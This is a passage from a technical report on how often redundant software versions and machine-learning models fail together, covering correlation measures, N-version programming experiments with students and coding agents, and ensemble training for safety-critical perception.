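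p̄_A p̄_B + (1 − p̄_A)(1 − p̄_B)/(k − 1),

where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. The second term assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

CAPA can also be calculated without the models' probabilities, by giving each model's chosen answer a probability of 1. If the images in the example belong to ten classes, CAPA is 0.59 when the models give the same wrong answer in all 300 joint failures and 0.28 when they never do. Error consistency is 0.58 in both cases. With only two classes, models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so this version of CAPA equals error consistency.

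Goel and colleagues prefer to use probabilities because comparing only the models' answers can exaggerate small differences. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and the other gives them 51% and 49%, their answers are opposite although the models are almost identical. But a deployed classifier normally gives its most probable answer every time instead of drawing one at random, so the probabilistic version is unsuitable for counting joint failures. Suppose two identical copies of a network choose between two options, are right half the time and always give their choice a probability of 60%. Whenever one copy fails, so does the other, yet their probabilistic CAPA is only 0.04. For a safety argument, the version without probabilities is better, together with the actual number of identical errors.

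### Measures for redundant systems

Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* uses two measures for systems with two versions: the similarity of the models' error sets (the inputs each model gets wrong) and the dependence between the inputs the models receive. When both models read the same image, diversity can come only from differences between their error sets, which in the example share 300 of their 500 members. When one model reads images from two cameras, the error set is the same, so diversity can come only from differences between the images. Engineers can study these effects separately by running two models on one camera's images and then one model on both cameras' images. They cannot do this with a camera and a lidar, because a network trained on images cannot read a point cloud. For such a pair, they have to rely on the joint record of failures.

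In his work on three-version systems, Machida also defines the coverage of errors as the share of inputs on which at least one model is right, and the certainty of accurate prediction as the share on which all are right. In the example, these are 0.97 and 0.93. Adding a model never lowers coverage and never raises certainty. Coverage is the best accuracy an adjudicator could reach by picking one of the models' answers, and a particular voting rule may be less accurate.

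Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measure what voting achieves. They study sets of programs that language models wrote for the same problem, and count a program or a majority vote as correct only if it passes every test for that problem. Their redundancy effectiveness is

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members)/(reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

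They calculate the reliability expected under independence from the share of tests that each program passes. These shares give the probability that a majority passes a single test, which they raise to the power of the number of tests. To calculate effectiveness, they add up the gains from voting over many sets of programs and divide by the total gain expected under independence, because the ratio for a single set is unstable when there is almost nothing to gain. An effectiveness of 1 means that voting achieved all of the expected gain. Their votes of three and five programs achieved less than half of it.

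The same calculation works for two equally reliable channels when the system needs only one of them to work, and the effectiveness is then exactly 1 − ρ. In the example, adding the second model reduces the failure rate from 5% to 3%, a drop of 2 percentage points. If the models failed independently, the rate would fall to 0.25%, a drop of 4.75 points. The effectiveness is therefore 2/4.75, or about 0.42.

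However, a pair of channels can have high effectiveness and still fall seriously short on safety. If each channel fails once in 1,000 encounters and ρ is 0.1, the effectiveness is 0.90, but both channels still fail together about 100 times more often than independence predicts. Effectiveness is a reasonable way to judge whether a second version is worth its cost, but not whether the joint failure rate is low enough.

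Nogueira and colleagues also calculate a Z score, the difference between the observed and expected number of joint failures divided by its standard deviation under independence. For the example it is about 58, which rules out chance. The Z score equals ρ multiplied by √(N − 1), where N is the number of images, so 1,000 images in the same proportions would give only 18. A larger Z score can therefore come from more data rather than stronger dependence.

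### Do diversity scores predict ensemble accuracy?

Designers of ensembles hoped to use a diversity score to choose which models to combine. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten scores, including Q, ρ, disagreement, the double-fault rate and a multi-model version of kappa. Another of the ten was the variance across inputs in the share of models that are right, an empirical counterpart of the variance of Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function.

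Their simulations began with favourable conditions, in which all the models in a team had about the same accuracy and every pair was about equally dependent. Each score predicted the advantage of majority voting over the best single model, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 or −1 means that one quantity gives the exact order of the other.) Next they allowed some pairs to be more dependent than others and listed every possible pattern of results for three models that each classify 18 of 30 objects correctly. The rank correlation with the accuracy of the vote fell to about 0.5 for nine of the scores and 0.74 for the best. In one of these patterns, the average error correlation was negative, which indicates high diversity, yet the vote was right on only 17 objects, one fewer than each model alone.

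With real data the connection nearly disappeared. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to tell malignant from benign breast tumours, giving each classifier different measurements from the same patients. The scores' rank correlations with the improvement from majority voting were between 0.17 and 0.38 in absolute value, and they concluded that the scores had "no useful predictive value". Teams with a higher double-fault rate, meaning more joint failures, even tended to gain slightly more from voting, perhaps because weaker teams had more room to improve. Kuncheva and Whitaker caution that teams of three may not be typical and that the improvements were small in any case, though choosing between good designs usually means choosing between small improvements.

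The double-fault rate did better in their further experiments with nine classifiers, where it was among the scores most closely related to the accuracy of the vote itself. Shipp and Kuncheva similarly found a reasonable correlation for only two of ten scores, the double-fault rate and the variance in difficulty. This did not surprise them, because both scores are indirectly connected to accuracy. A team whose members make few errors also makes few joint errors, however similar the members are.

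*An analysis of diversity measures* (Tang, Suganthan and Yao, 2006) explains much of the failure by showing that six of the scores depend only on the models' average accuracy and the sum, over all inputs, of the squared number of models that are wrong. Once the average accuracy is fixed, that sum depends only on the total number of joint failures between pairs. The scores therefore cannot show whether failures between pairs add up to wrong majorities. In two of the three-version cases described earlier, all six scores are the same, but the majority failed 600 times per million in one and 1,400 times per million in the other.

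Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example with three models and a score based on how evenly the votes divide. The score is at its maximum both when two models are always right and one is always wrong, and when two are always wrong and one is always right. The majority vote is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second. Disagreement helps when it breaks up a wrong majority, and a score that does not depend on which side is right cannot measure this.

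When numerical estimates are combined by simple averaging, the squared error of the combined estimate always equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their average squared distance from their mean. For example, if two channels estimate the distance to a pedestrian 20 metres away as 18 and 24 metres, their mean is 21. Their squared errors average 10, their squared distances from the mean average 9, and the squared error of the combined estimate is 10 − 9 = 1. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends this relation to several other measures of error, each with its own matching way of combining the outputs. In these cases the expected error equals the models' average bias plus their average variance minus a diversity term that does not depend on the correct answers.

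For right-or-wrong decisions, Wood and colleagues found no such general formula, and the effect of diversity depends on what the correct answers are. Even where the formula holds, they advise against simply maximising diversity, because changes that increase it can also increase bias or variance. A safety argument should therefore rest on the measured failure rate of the complete combination, under the adjudication rule that the car will use, with diversity scores as aids to diagnosis.

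### A measurement procedure

Engineers first need a definition of failure that matches the safety claim, such as the one already given for encounters with pedestrians. They then run both channels on the same encounters, recorded at the same time, because error rates from separate test sets cannot show how often the channels fail together. The encounters should not have influenced the training or selection of either channel.

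The correct answers also need an independent source. If annotators review only the pedestrians that the camera or the lidar detected, the record will omit anyone both channels missed. Wrong labels can cause the opposite error. If an annotator marks a pedestrian on an empty road, two channels that correctly report it as empty will appear to fail together. Someone should therefore inspect every apparent joint failure. Storing each channel's output for every encounter also lets other engineers recalculate the results under a different adjudication rule. Goel and colleagues urge developers of language models to publish their results for each question for a similar reason.

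Failures differ in the harm they can cause, so the engineers should assign each encounter a hazard weight before they see the results. The weight might depend on the car's speed and on whether the pedestrian is in its path. The weighted joint failure rate is the total weight of the encounters in which both channels fail, divided by the total weight of all encounters. The results should still include the unweighted counts. If only ten of 300 joint failures are dangerous, the evidence about dangerous failures rests on ten events, and citing all 300 would make it look more precise than it is.

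Results should also be reported separately for each operating condition. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 images show night driving, and each model is wrong on 490 of them but on only ten of the 9,200 daytime images. If the models fail independently within each condition, they will fail together on about 300 night images and almost never by day. These totals match the original table, so the overall correlation of 0.58 comes entirely from mixing day and night. If night driving makes up 1% of real use instead of 8%, the joint failure rate falls from 3% to about 0.4%, but the ratio of that rate to the one expected under independence rises from 12 to about 72. An overall score therefore depends on the mix of conditions in the test set as well as on the models. Nogueira and colleagues separate ordinary tests from edge cases for a similar reason.

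The final step is to calculate a confidence interval for the joint failure rate. With 300 joint failures in 10,000 independent trials, the 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 3.4%. For ρ or kappa, Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a sample of the same size from the recorded trials, with replacement and keeping each pair of results together, and recalculate the measure each time. The middle 95% of the values form the interval. Bootstrapping does not work for the joint failure rate if the record contains no joint failures, because every sample will also contain none and the interval will have zero width.

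In that case one can calculate how high the rate could be without making the result implausible. If the true joint failure rate is q, the probability of no joint failures in N independent trials is (1 − q)^N, which is close to e^(−Nq) when q is small. Setting this to 0.05 gives

q = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If N independent trials produce no joint failure, the upper limit on the joint failure rate is about 3/N at 95% confidence. This is the source of the factor of three in the driving distances that Gottschalk and colleagues calculated. Ten thousand trials without a joint failure therefore support a claim of no more than about one in 3,300, and a claim of one in a million needs three million trials. A single joint failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N. In the day-and-night example, independence would imply about one joint failure per million daytime images, but finding none in 9,200 such images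 supports a limit of only about 330 per million.

Counting every video frame as a trial overstates N. At 30 frames a second, a five-second encounter produces 150 frames of the same pedestrian in the same light, and a channel that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next. Ten thousand such frames contain only about 67 encounters. If none of them includes a joint failure, the upper limit on the joint failure rate is about 4.5%, not the 0.03% calculated from frames. Gottschalk and colleagues count one frame for every one to ten metres driven, roughly assuming that correlation is high within the first metre and mostly gone after ten. But in fog that lasts for the whole journey, even frames ten metres apart can be correlated. Encounters from one journey also share the weather, the road and the state of the sensors, so bootstrapping should resample whole journeys, and a claim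 about fog needs data from many separate foggy days.

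## How often separately built programs and models fail together

Coincident failures are easiest to study on a task whose correct answers a computer can calculate, because experimenters can then run every version on a million inputs without labeling them by hand. Two experiments forty years apart used one such task. Students wrote the programs in the first, and AI coding agents wrote them in the second.

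### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe an experiment in which students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine separately wrote Pascal programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program takes up to 100 radar points and checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult textbooks but not one another. Before they began, Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier project had exposed. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and every student got a different set because a common set might have removed the same faults from all the programs.

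The 27 programs ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 in all were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst program failed on 9,656 inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply about 127 such inputs, a figure that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) also gives. The excess is proportionally much larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with about 0.5 expected under independence, and eight programs failed at once on two of those 704.

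Programs written by students at two universities 2,000 miles apart still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Knight and Leveson had expected that students at the same university might make similar mistakes, but all the common faults in their preliminary analysis involved both universities.

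About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. In one case, students had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another failed. In another case, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. That is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the comparison function that all the students had to use. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. The same mistake can therefore produce failures that overlap completely or hardly at all, depending on the rest of the program. Reviewing code for shared mistakes is useful, but it can't replace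 recording which inputs make several programs fail.

One objection to the experiment is that students, not professional engineers, wrote the programs. Knight and Leveson answer that the student with the most experience of real-time software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also wrote a program with several shared faults. A stronger objection is that the programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines, so the experiment cannot show how often large systems share faults in the connections between their parts. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment more broadly, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it tested one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The experiment refutes that hypothesis for this task but, as Knight and Leveson note in the original paper, does not show that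 three programs are no better than one.

### The same specification given to coding agents

A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents from five systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They used 23 models and asked each for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case screening like the original. Most of the others never produced the required program.

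On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages still failed on the same inputs. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 24 for the 18 Python programs, 5 for the 17 Rust programs and 3 for the 13 Pascal programs.

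The main cause was one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger when the triangle is long and flat. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that these points do not fit in a circle of radius 6. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a wrong shortcut, since it is clear enough what fitting in a circle means.

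Ron and colleagues then formed every possible set of three programs, 17,296 in all, and had each set vote on the same million inputs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three. The 99th percentile fell from 6,004 to 419 and the maximum from 10,469 to 419. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

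The repeated appearance of 419 shows what the voting did. Ron and colleagues do not list each program's failures in their paper, but their totals fit a simple pattern:

- Sixteen programs fail on the same 419 inputs and no others.
- Two programs fail on those 419 inputs and on others besides, 969 and 10,469 in total.
- One program fails on 435 inputs that no other program gets wrong.
- Two programs share a different fault that affects ten inputs.
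- The other 27 never fail.

This pattern is a reconstruction, but it reproduces the published counts of observed and expected coincidences, the means, the percentiles and the distribution of pairwise correlations.

A vote fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its three members come from the 18 programs with the shared fault. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18 and 30 ways to add a program without the fault, which makes 4,590 sets. Another 816 sets contain three faulty programs, for a total of 5,406. A further 46 sets contain both programs with the ten-input fault. The mean is therefore

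(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10)/17,296 = 130.99,

as published. The remaining 11,844 sets never fail, which also matches the paper.

Each set of three programs fails 419 times, ten times or not at all, and 131 is only the mean. A developer who picks three programs at random has a 31% chance of getting a system in which voting removes none of the failures caused by the circumcircle fault, and the votes give no sign of this. The improvement in the mean comes mostly from removing failures unique to one program. These account for about 230 of the 387 failures of an average program, and voting removed all of them, including more than 10,000 in the worst program. Shared faults account for the other 157, which voting reduced only to 131. Voting among five programs would still leave a 27% chance of a system with the circumcircle fault.

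In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated the effect of voting among the students' programs, which allows a direct comparison. The voting figures that assume independence are calculated from the individual failure rates, and the figure for the agents' largest group of simultaneous failures comes from the reconstruction.

| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
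|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures of one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Mean failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, expected under independence | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents' programs were better than the students' individually but worse in combination. Voting reduced the students' failures by a factor of 19 and the agents' by a factor of three. The number of inputs on which at least two programs failed is a misleading measure of this, because it counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or 18, and a vote of three is much more likely to fail when 18 do. That number was ten times the independent prediction for the students and less than four times for the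 agents, which suggests the opposite result.

The comparison is limited because the two experiments generated their inputs separately and used different reference programs. Ron and colleagues took only one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so repeating the experiment might change how many programs share the fault. The specification has been public for decades, and some models may have been trained on it. That might have made their programs more accurate, more alike or both.

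### Twelve models on 224 programming problems

One specification with one dominant fault gives little evidence of how often such faults occur. Nogueira and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems, each with about 30 tests. Twelve language models attempted each problem in five programming languages with three kinds of prompt, five times per combination, producing about 200,000 programs. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed others.

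Among these partly correct programs, 66% of pairs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. With ten ordinary tests per problem, the average Z score of 2.04 corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.7. That correlation applies only to pairs in which both programs are faulty, and many of the pairs a developer might deploy would have no known faults.

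On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average Z score rose to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike under difficult conditions. However, there were about 21 edge cases per problem. With that many tests, the correlation from the ordinary tests would give a Z of about 3.0, so most of the increase may have nothing to do with difficulty.

The choice of model mattered more than the language or the prompt. Votes of three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, while votes that mixed models achieved 44%. Mixing languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts raised it from 41% to 44%. Even a prompt that asked for unconventional solutions hardly changed which tests the programs failed. The best combination of two models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the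 expected improvement with three programs and 69% with five.

Voting raised average reliability only slightly in absolute terms, from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. No pair of models was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS reached 0.98 by itself and 0.97 with its best partner, GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who can identify the best model in advance therefore gains nothing from these votes, at least on average.

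Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems to find the causes. On one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had made the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of examining how the values were arranged. This mistake caused different programs to fail on different tests. Voting can correct such failures as long as they occur on different inputs, but on a new set of inputs the programs might fail together.

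On another problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and all of them ran out of time on the same tests. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, while the strongest models avoided the mistake. In this study, the stronger models also had failure patterns less similar to those of other models. This may not hold for today's best systems, since the largest models were not included. The study also left out problems that had been very easy or very hard for earlier models, and most models would fail together on the very hard ones.

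A failing program may crash or produce a strange output that an adjudicator can reject, but in the comparison on Colombian law, the wrong options that language models chose in common looked like any other answer.

### Small networks on letters and photographs

Image classifiers are closer to the car's camera channel. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters from EMNIST and small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. They separately varied whether the two networks had the same training images, the same architecture and the same method of setting their initial weights. They ran each combination ten times.

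| | EMNIST letters | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, same training images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Error correlation, separate training images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Average accuracy, same training images | 91% | 72% |
| Average accuracy, separate training images | 90% | 66% |

Only the training images made a clear difference. Changing the architecture or the initial weights moved the correlation by no more than about 0.01. The architectures were not very different, however, since one simply had a third convolutional layer where the other had two. (A convolutional layer searches an image for small local patterns.)

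Lower correlation did not mean fewer joint failures. The formula for two channels estimates that both networks are wrong on about 6.5% of letters, whether or not they share training images, because the lower accuracy offsets the lower correlation. For photographs, the estimate rises from about 22% to 26% when the training images are separate. The drop in accuracy on photographs is surprising, because Gottschalk and colleagues gave every network only half of the available training images to make the comparison fair. The drop also makes it hard to tell how much of the lower correlation comes from separating the data and how much from having less accurate networks.

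To check whether the dependence came only from mixing easy and difficult images, they then sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If difficulty fully explained the dependence, and the networks' uncertainty measured difficulty well, errors within each group would be nearly independent. Instead, the correlation was close to 1 in the groups where the networks were most certain. It fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain group, which is still far from independence. The networks presumably made few errors when they were confident, but those errors were almost always shared, so an adjudicator could not detect them from low confidence or disagreement.

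Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to fail independently by adding a penalty whenever one network was wrong and the other gave a high probability to the same wrong answer. With a mild penalty, the correlation on letters fell to about 0.5 and the accuracy of the combined networks rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. With an extreme penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks dropped from 91% to about 72%. Two completely independent networks that are each wrong on 28% of images would both be wrong on 7.8% of them, which is more than the 6.5% for ordinary networks with a correlation of 0.71.

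With five networks, the same method lowered the correlation partly by making some of them less accurate. Under a strong penalty, the average correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.43, but one network's accuracy fell to 39%. At least one of the five was right on 93% of the letters, compared with 96% for five networks trained normally. A different penalty, applied to the correlation itself, made the correlation negative but improved the combined networks less than the first penalty did.

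The largest reduction came from giving the networks different inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues took three-dimensional models of handwritten digits, rotated them by five fixed angles and flattened each view into an image. Each of five networks received images from only one angle. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.24. At least one network was right on 97% of the digits, although individual accuracies ranged from 70% to 82%. A majority was right on 82% of the digits, compared with the 90% expected if the errors were independent. Penalising shared errors brought no further benefit.

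The five views are a very simple substitute for different sensors. They do not differ physically as a camera and a lidar do, and they have no equivalent of fog or a hidden pedestrian. Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary and do not apply them directly to camera, lidar and radar. The networks are also tiny by current standards, but the large image classifiers described earlier tended to all be right or all be wrong on the same ImageNet photographs, which suggests that the dependence is not limited to small networks.

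### Why they fail on the same inputs

Some inputs are hard for any method. A flat triangle is a harder test of geometric reasoning than most triangles, and a letter with half its strokes missing gives every network less information. The students reported surprisingly similar opinions about which parts of their task were hardest. Eckhardt and Lee assume this unequal difficulty, and separating the developers does not remove it.

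Developers can also make the same mistake because they approach a problem in the same way. The circumcircle, for example, is a natural answer to a question about three points and a circle, and it is right often enough to pass a short test. Networks can similarly learn the same shortcut. If most pedestrians in the training images stand upright on a pavement, two networks may both come to rely on an upright shape and miss somebody who has fallen over. This can happen even if their architectures and starting weights differ, as long as the shortcut works on their training data.

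Shared data is therefore a separate cause of joint failures. Language models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of public text, and Ron and colleagues list this overlap among the possible reasons for their result. Developers of image networks often start from the same pretrained backbone, a large part of a network that someone else has trained on general images. If that backbone discards the detail that distinguishes a pedestrian from a poster, every detector built on it will have difficulty recovering it. Gottschalk and colleagues' networks started from random weights, so their experiments do not include this cause. Networks with a common backbone could well be more alike.

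In other cases the versions agree, but the definition of a correct answer is wrong. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a simple reactor protection system. All the faults found by running the programs side by side came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. The teams interpreted the requirements differently, so five faults appeared in only one program and two appeared in two programs.

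A majority vote can also resolve an ambiguous specification the wrong way. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes using AI to build several versions of a drawing application from one specification. One part mixes printing colours from cyan, magenta, yellow and black. At 100% black, the other three inks no longer affect the colour on the screen, and the specification did not define what should happen to their values. Three of the four main versions set them to zero, so a user who then reduced the black had lost the original colour. The fourth kept the values, and Hickey changed the specification to require that. A majority vote would have chosen the behaviour he rejected. The versions shared a specification and part of their design, so the case shows how this can happen but not how often.

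Wrong labels have a similar effect on learned models. A handwritten capital I can look exactly like a small L. If a collection labels each one by what the writer intended, every classifier will get some wrong, and good classifiers will tend to get the same ones wrong. Part of the correlation between accurate networks' errors may therefore come from the test labels. Wrong labels in the training data are more dangerous, because the channels may learn the same error, and if the test set has the same labelling mistakes, the error will be scored as correct.

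It is sometimes unclear which kind of cause is responsible. Some of the agents' programs in the 2026 experiment failed because they compared angles in a way that is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision, much as the four students had done with cosines. Knight and Leveson attribute the students' error to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and say the specification was not to blame, while Ron and colleagues attribute the agents' error to an ambiguity in the same specification. Better developers would prevent errors caused by a poor understanding of numerical analysis, but would not necessarily prevent those caused by an ambiguous specification.

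Finally, testing can make the remaining failures more alike. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch mistakes that only one developer makes, while shared misunderstandings survive. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a simulation by Djambazov and Popov found that programs' failures became more dependent as the programs became more reliable. If the same is true of perception channels, the failures left after years of improvement will be those that redundancy covers least well.

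### The case for redundancy without independence

Hatton argued in 1997 that dependent failures do not make N-version programming a bad investment. Three versions of ordinary quality, voting together, might still be more reliable than one version built with the whole budget. He also expected the advantage to grow as developers aimed for higher reliability. In the votes described above, the average set of three failed less often than the average program in all three programming experiments, which supports at least the modest part of his argument.

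Littlewood and colleagues tested the argument on older data, the students' programs. They repeated their calculation after removing the best programs, to imitate a worse development process, and after removing the worst, to imitate a better one. When they removed the best programs, the benefit of voting fell from a factor of 15 to about 8, which agrees with Hatton. When they removed the worst, it first fell from 19 to 7, then rose to between 25 and 92 once ten or more were gone. The first drop occurred because the benefit is largest when voting masks the failures of one very bad program, so removing that program reduces it.

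A NASA experiment gave the opposite result. Researchers tested 20 programs on about 900,000 inputs each, under various simulated sensor failures. Voting only halved the failure rate in the condition where the programs were most reliable, with 38 failures per million, but reduced it by a factor of 64 in a condition with 6,387 failures per million. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to study this question. They conclude that dependence can rise or fall as versions improve, and that nobody can tell beforehand which will happen in a particular project.

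For a company that wants fewer failures on average, a threefold reduction may be worth the price, particularly now that an agent can write another version cheaply. Voting is also a reasonable protection when nobody knows which version is bad, as the program with 10,469 failures shows. But whether voting is better than a single good version depends on how else the company could use its effort. The circumcircle fault affects about one input in 2,400, so the screening with 200 cases had only an 8% chance of exposing it, whereas 10,000 cases would have had a 98% chance. When a reference program can check the answers, longer testing would do more about this fault than voting among three or five versions. No reference program recognises pedestrians perfectly, so a car's developers can't simply run the same number of tests.

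A safety argument must hold for the particular combination of channels in the car, not just on average. That combination may be among the 31% that inherit the shared fault rather than the 68% with no observed failure. Even if a set of three passes a million independent tests, the result only supports an upper limit of about three failures per million. Claiming a lower rate requires an assumption about dependence, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, find that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace the missing experimental evidence.

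## Training models to fail differently

Separately trained models share failures when they share data, labels or ways of processing an input. A developer can change each of these, though some changes take far more resources than others. Based on the evidence, the options from weakest to strongest are roughly the random seed, the training settings, the architecture, the training objective, the source of pretraining, the training data and labels, and the form of the input. Using a separate team with its own tools is harder to rank because it helps only through the other differences it produces.

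| What differs | Common cause it can remove | What the channels still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Data, labels, architecture, pretraining |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | One badly chosen setting | Data, labels, architecture, pretraining |
| Architecture | Weaknesses of one way of processing images | Data, labels, often pretraining |
| Training objective | Shortcuts that one objective rewards | Anything the training images omit |
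| Pretraining source | Details that one backbone discards | Labelled data for the final task |
| Training data and labels | Gaps in one collection, one supplier's labelling mistakes | The sensor, the task definition, conditions missing from both collections |
| Input representation | Sensitivity to one way of presenting a scene | Anything the sensor did not record |
| Team and tool chain | Bugs in shared code, one team's habits | The specification, the difficulty of the inputs |

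### Changing only the seed

The simplest method is to train the same network several times, which produces a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave the standard recipe. It uses five networks by default, each of which starts from its own random weights and sees the whole training set in its own random order. At run time, the system averages the networks' probabilities for each class. On ImageNet, one network was wrong on 22.2% of images, an ensemble of two on 20.5%, five on 19.1% and ten on 18.7%, so most of the gain came from the first few networks.

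Different seeds lead to different networks because many sets of weights fit the training examples about equally well. Training repeatedly adjusts the current weights to reduce the error on those examples, so the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which set a network reaches. Two such networks can agree on the training images and still differ on new ones. Older ensemble methods varied their models by training each on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse.

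Training with a new random seed cannot make up for missing data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The ensemble became less certain about the letters as they added networks, as it should with unfamiliar inputs. But the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1, and nothing in the training data could have taught them the difference.

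Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether an ensemble offers anything that one larger network does not. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, a common image network, with a single wider network. They measured the squared error of the predicted probabilities, called the Brier score, for which lower is better. Both scored 0.084 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.210 on a newer set collected in the same way. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their gains.

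For single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles followed the same relationship, even when they mixed architectures, so an ensemble did about as well on unfamiliar images as a single network with the same accuracy on familiar ones. The ensemble's members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but only because each was less certain there. At a given level of average uncertainty, they disagreed about equally on familiar and unfamiliar images.

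The paper still recommends ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, since training one larger network to match them can be hard. For a safety argument, though, its results suggest that five networks trained with different seeds should count as one better channel rather than five.

### Changing the training method

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) provides the best evidence for ranking the larger changes. It compares 82 models with a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The main comparison includes only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, to keep differences in accuracy from distorting the results. For each pair, the paper reports the share of images that exactly one model classified correctly. This share and the two models' accuracies determine the joint failure rate and error correlation given below.

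| Second model | Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Both wrong | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Seed | 19.6% | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 with heavy dropout | Training settings | 19.4% | 0.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 17.8% | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 17.3% | 0.60 |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 17.7% | 0.65 |
| CLIP-S | Objective and pretraining data | 15.6% | 0.54 |
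| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and pretraining data, no training on ImageNet labels | 12.7% | 0.37 |

Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which compares patches from all over an image, whereas a ResNet builds its answer from small local patterns. SimCLR first learns to recognise two altered copies of one picture as a pair, then learns the labels. CLIP and ALIGN learn by matching pictures with text from the web.

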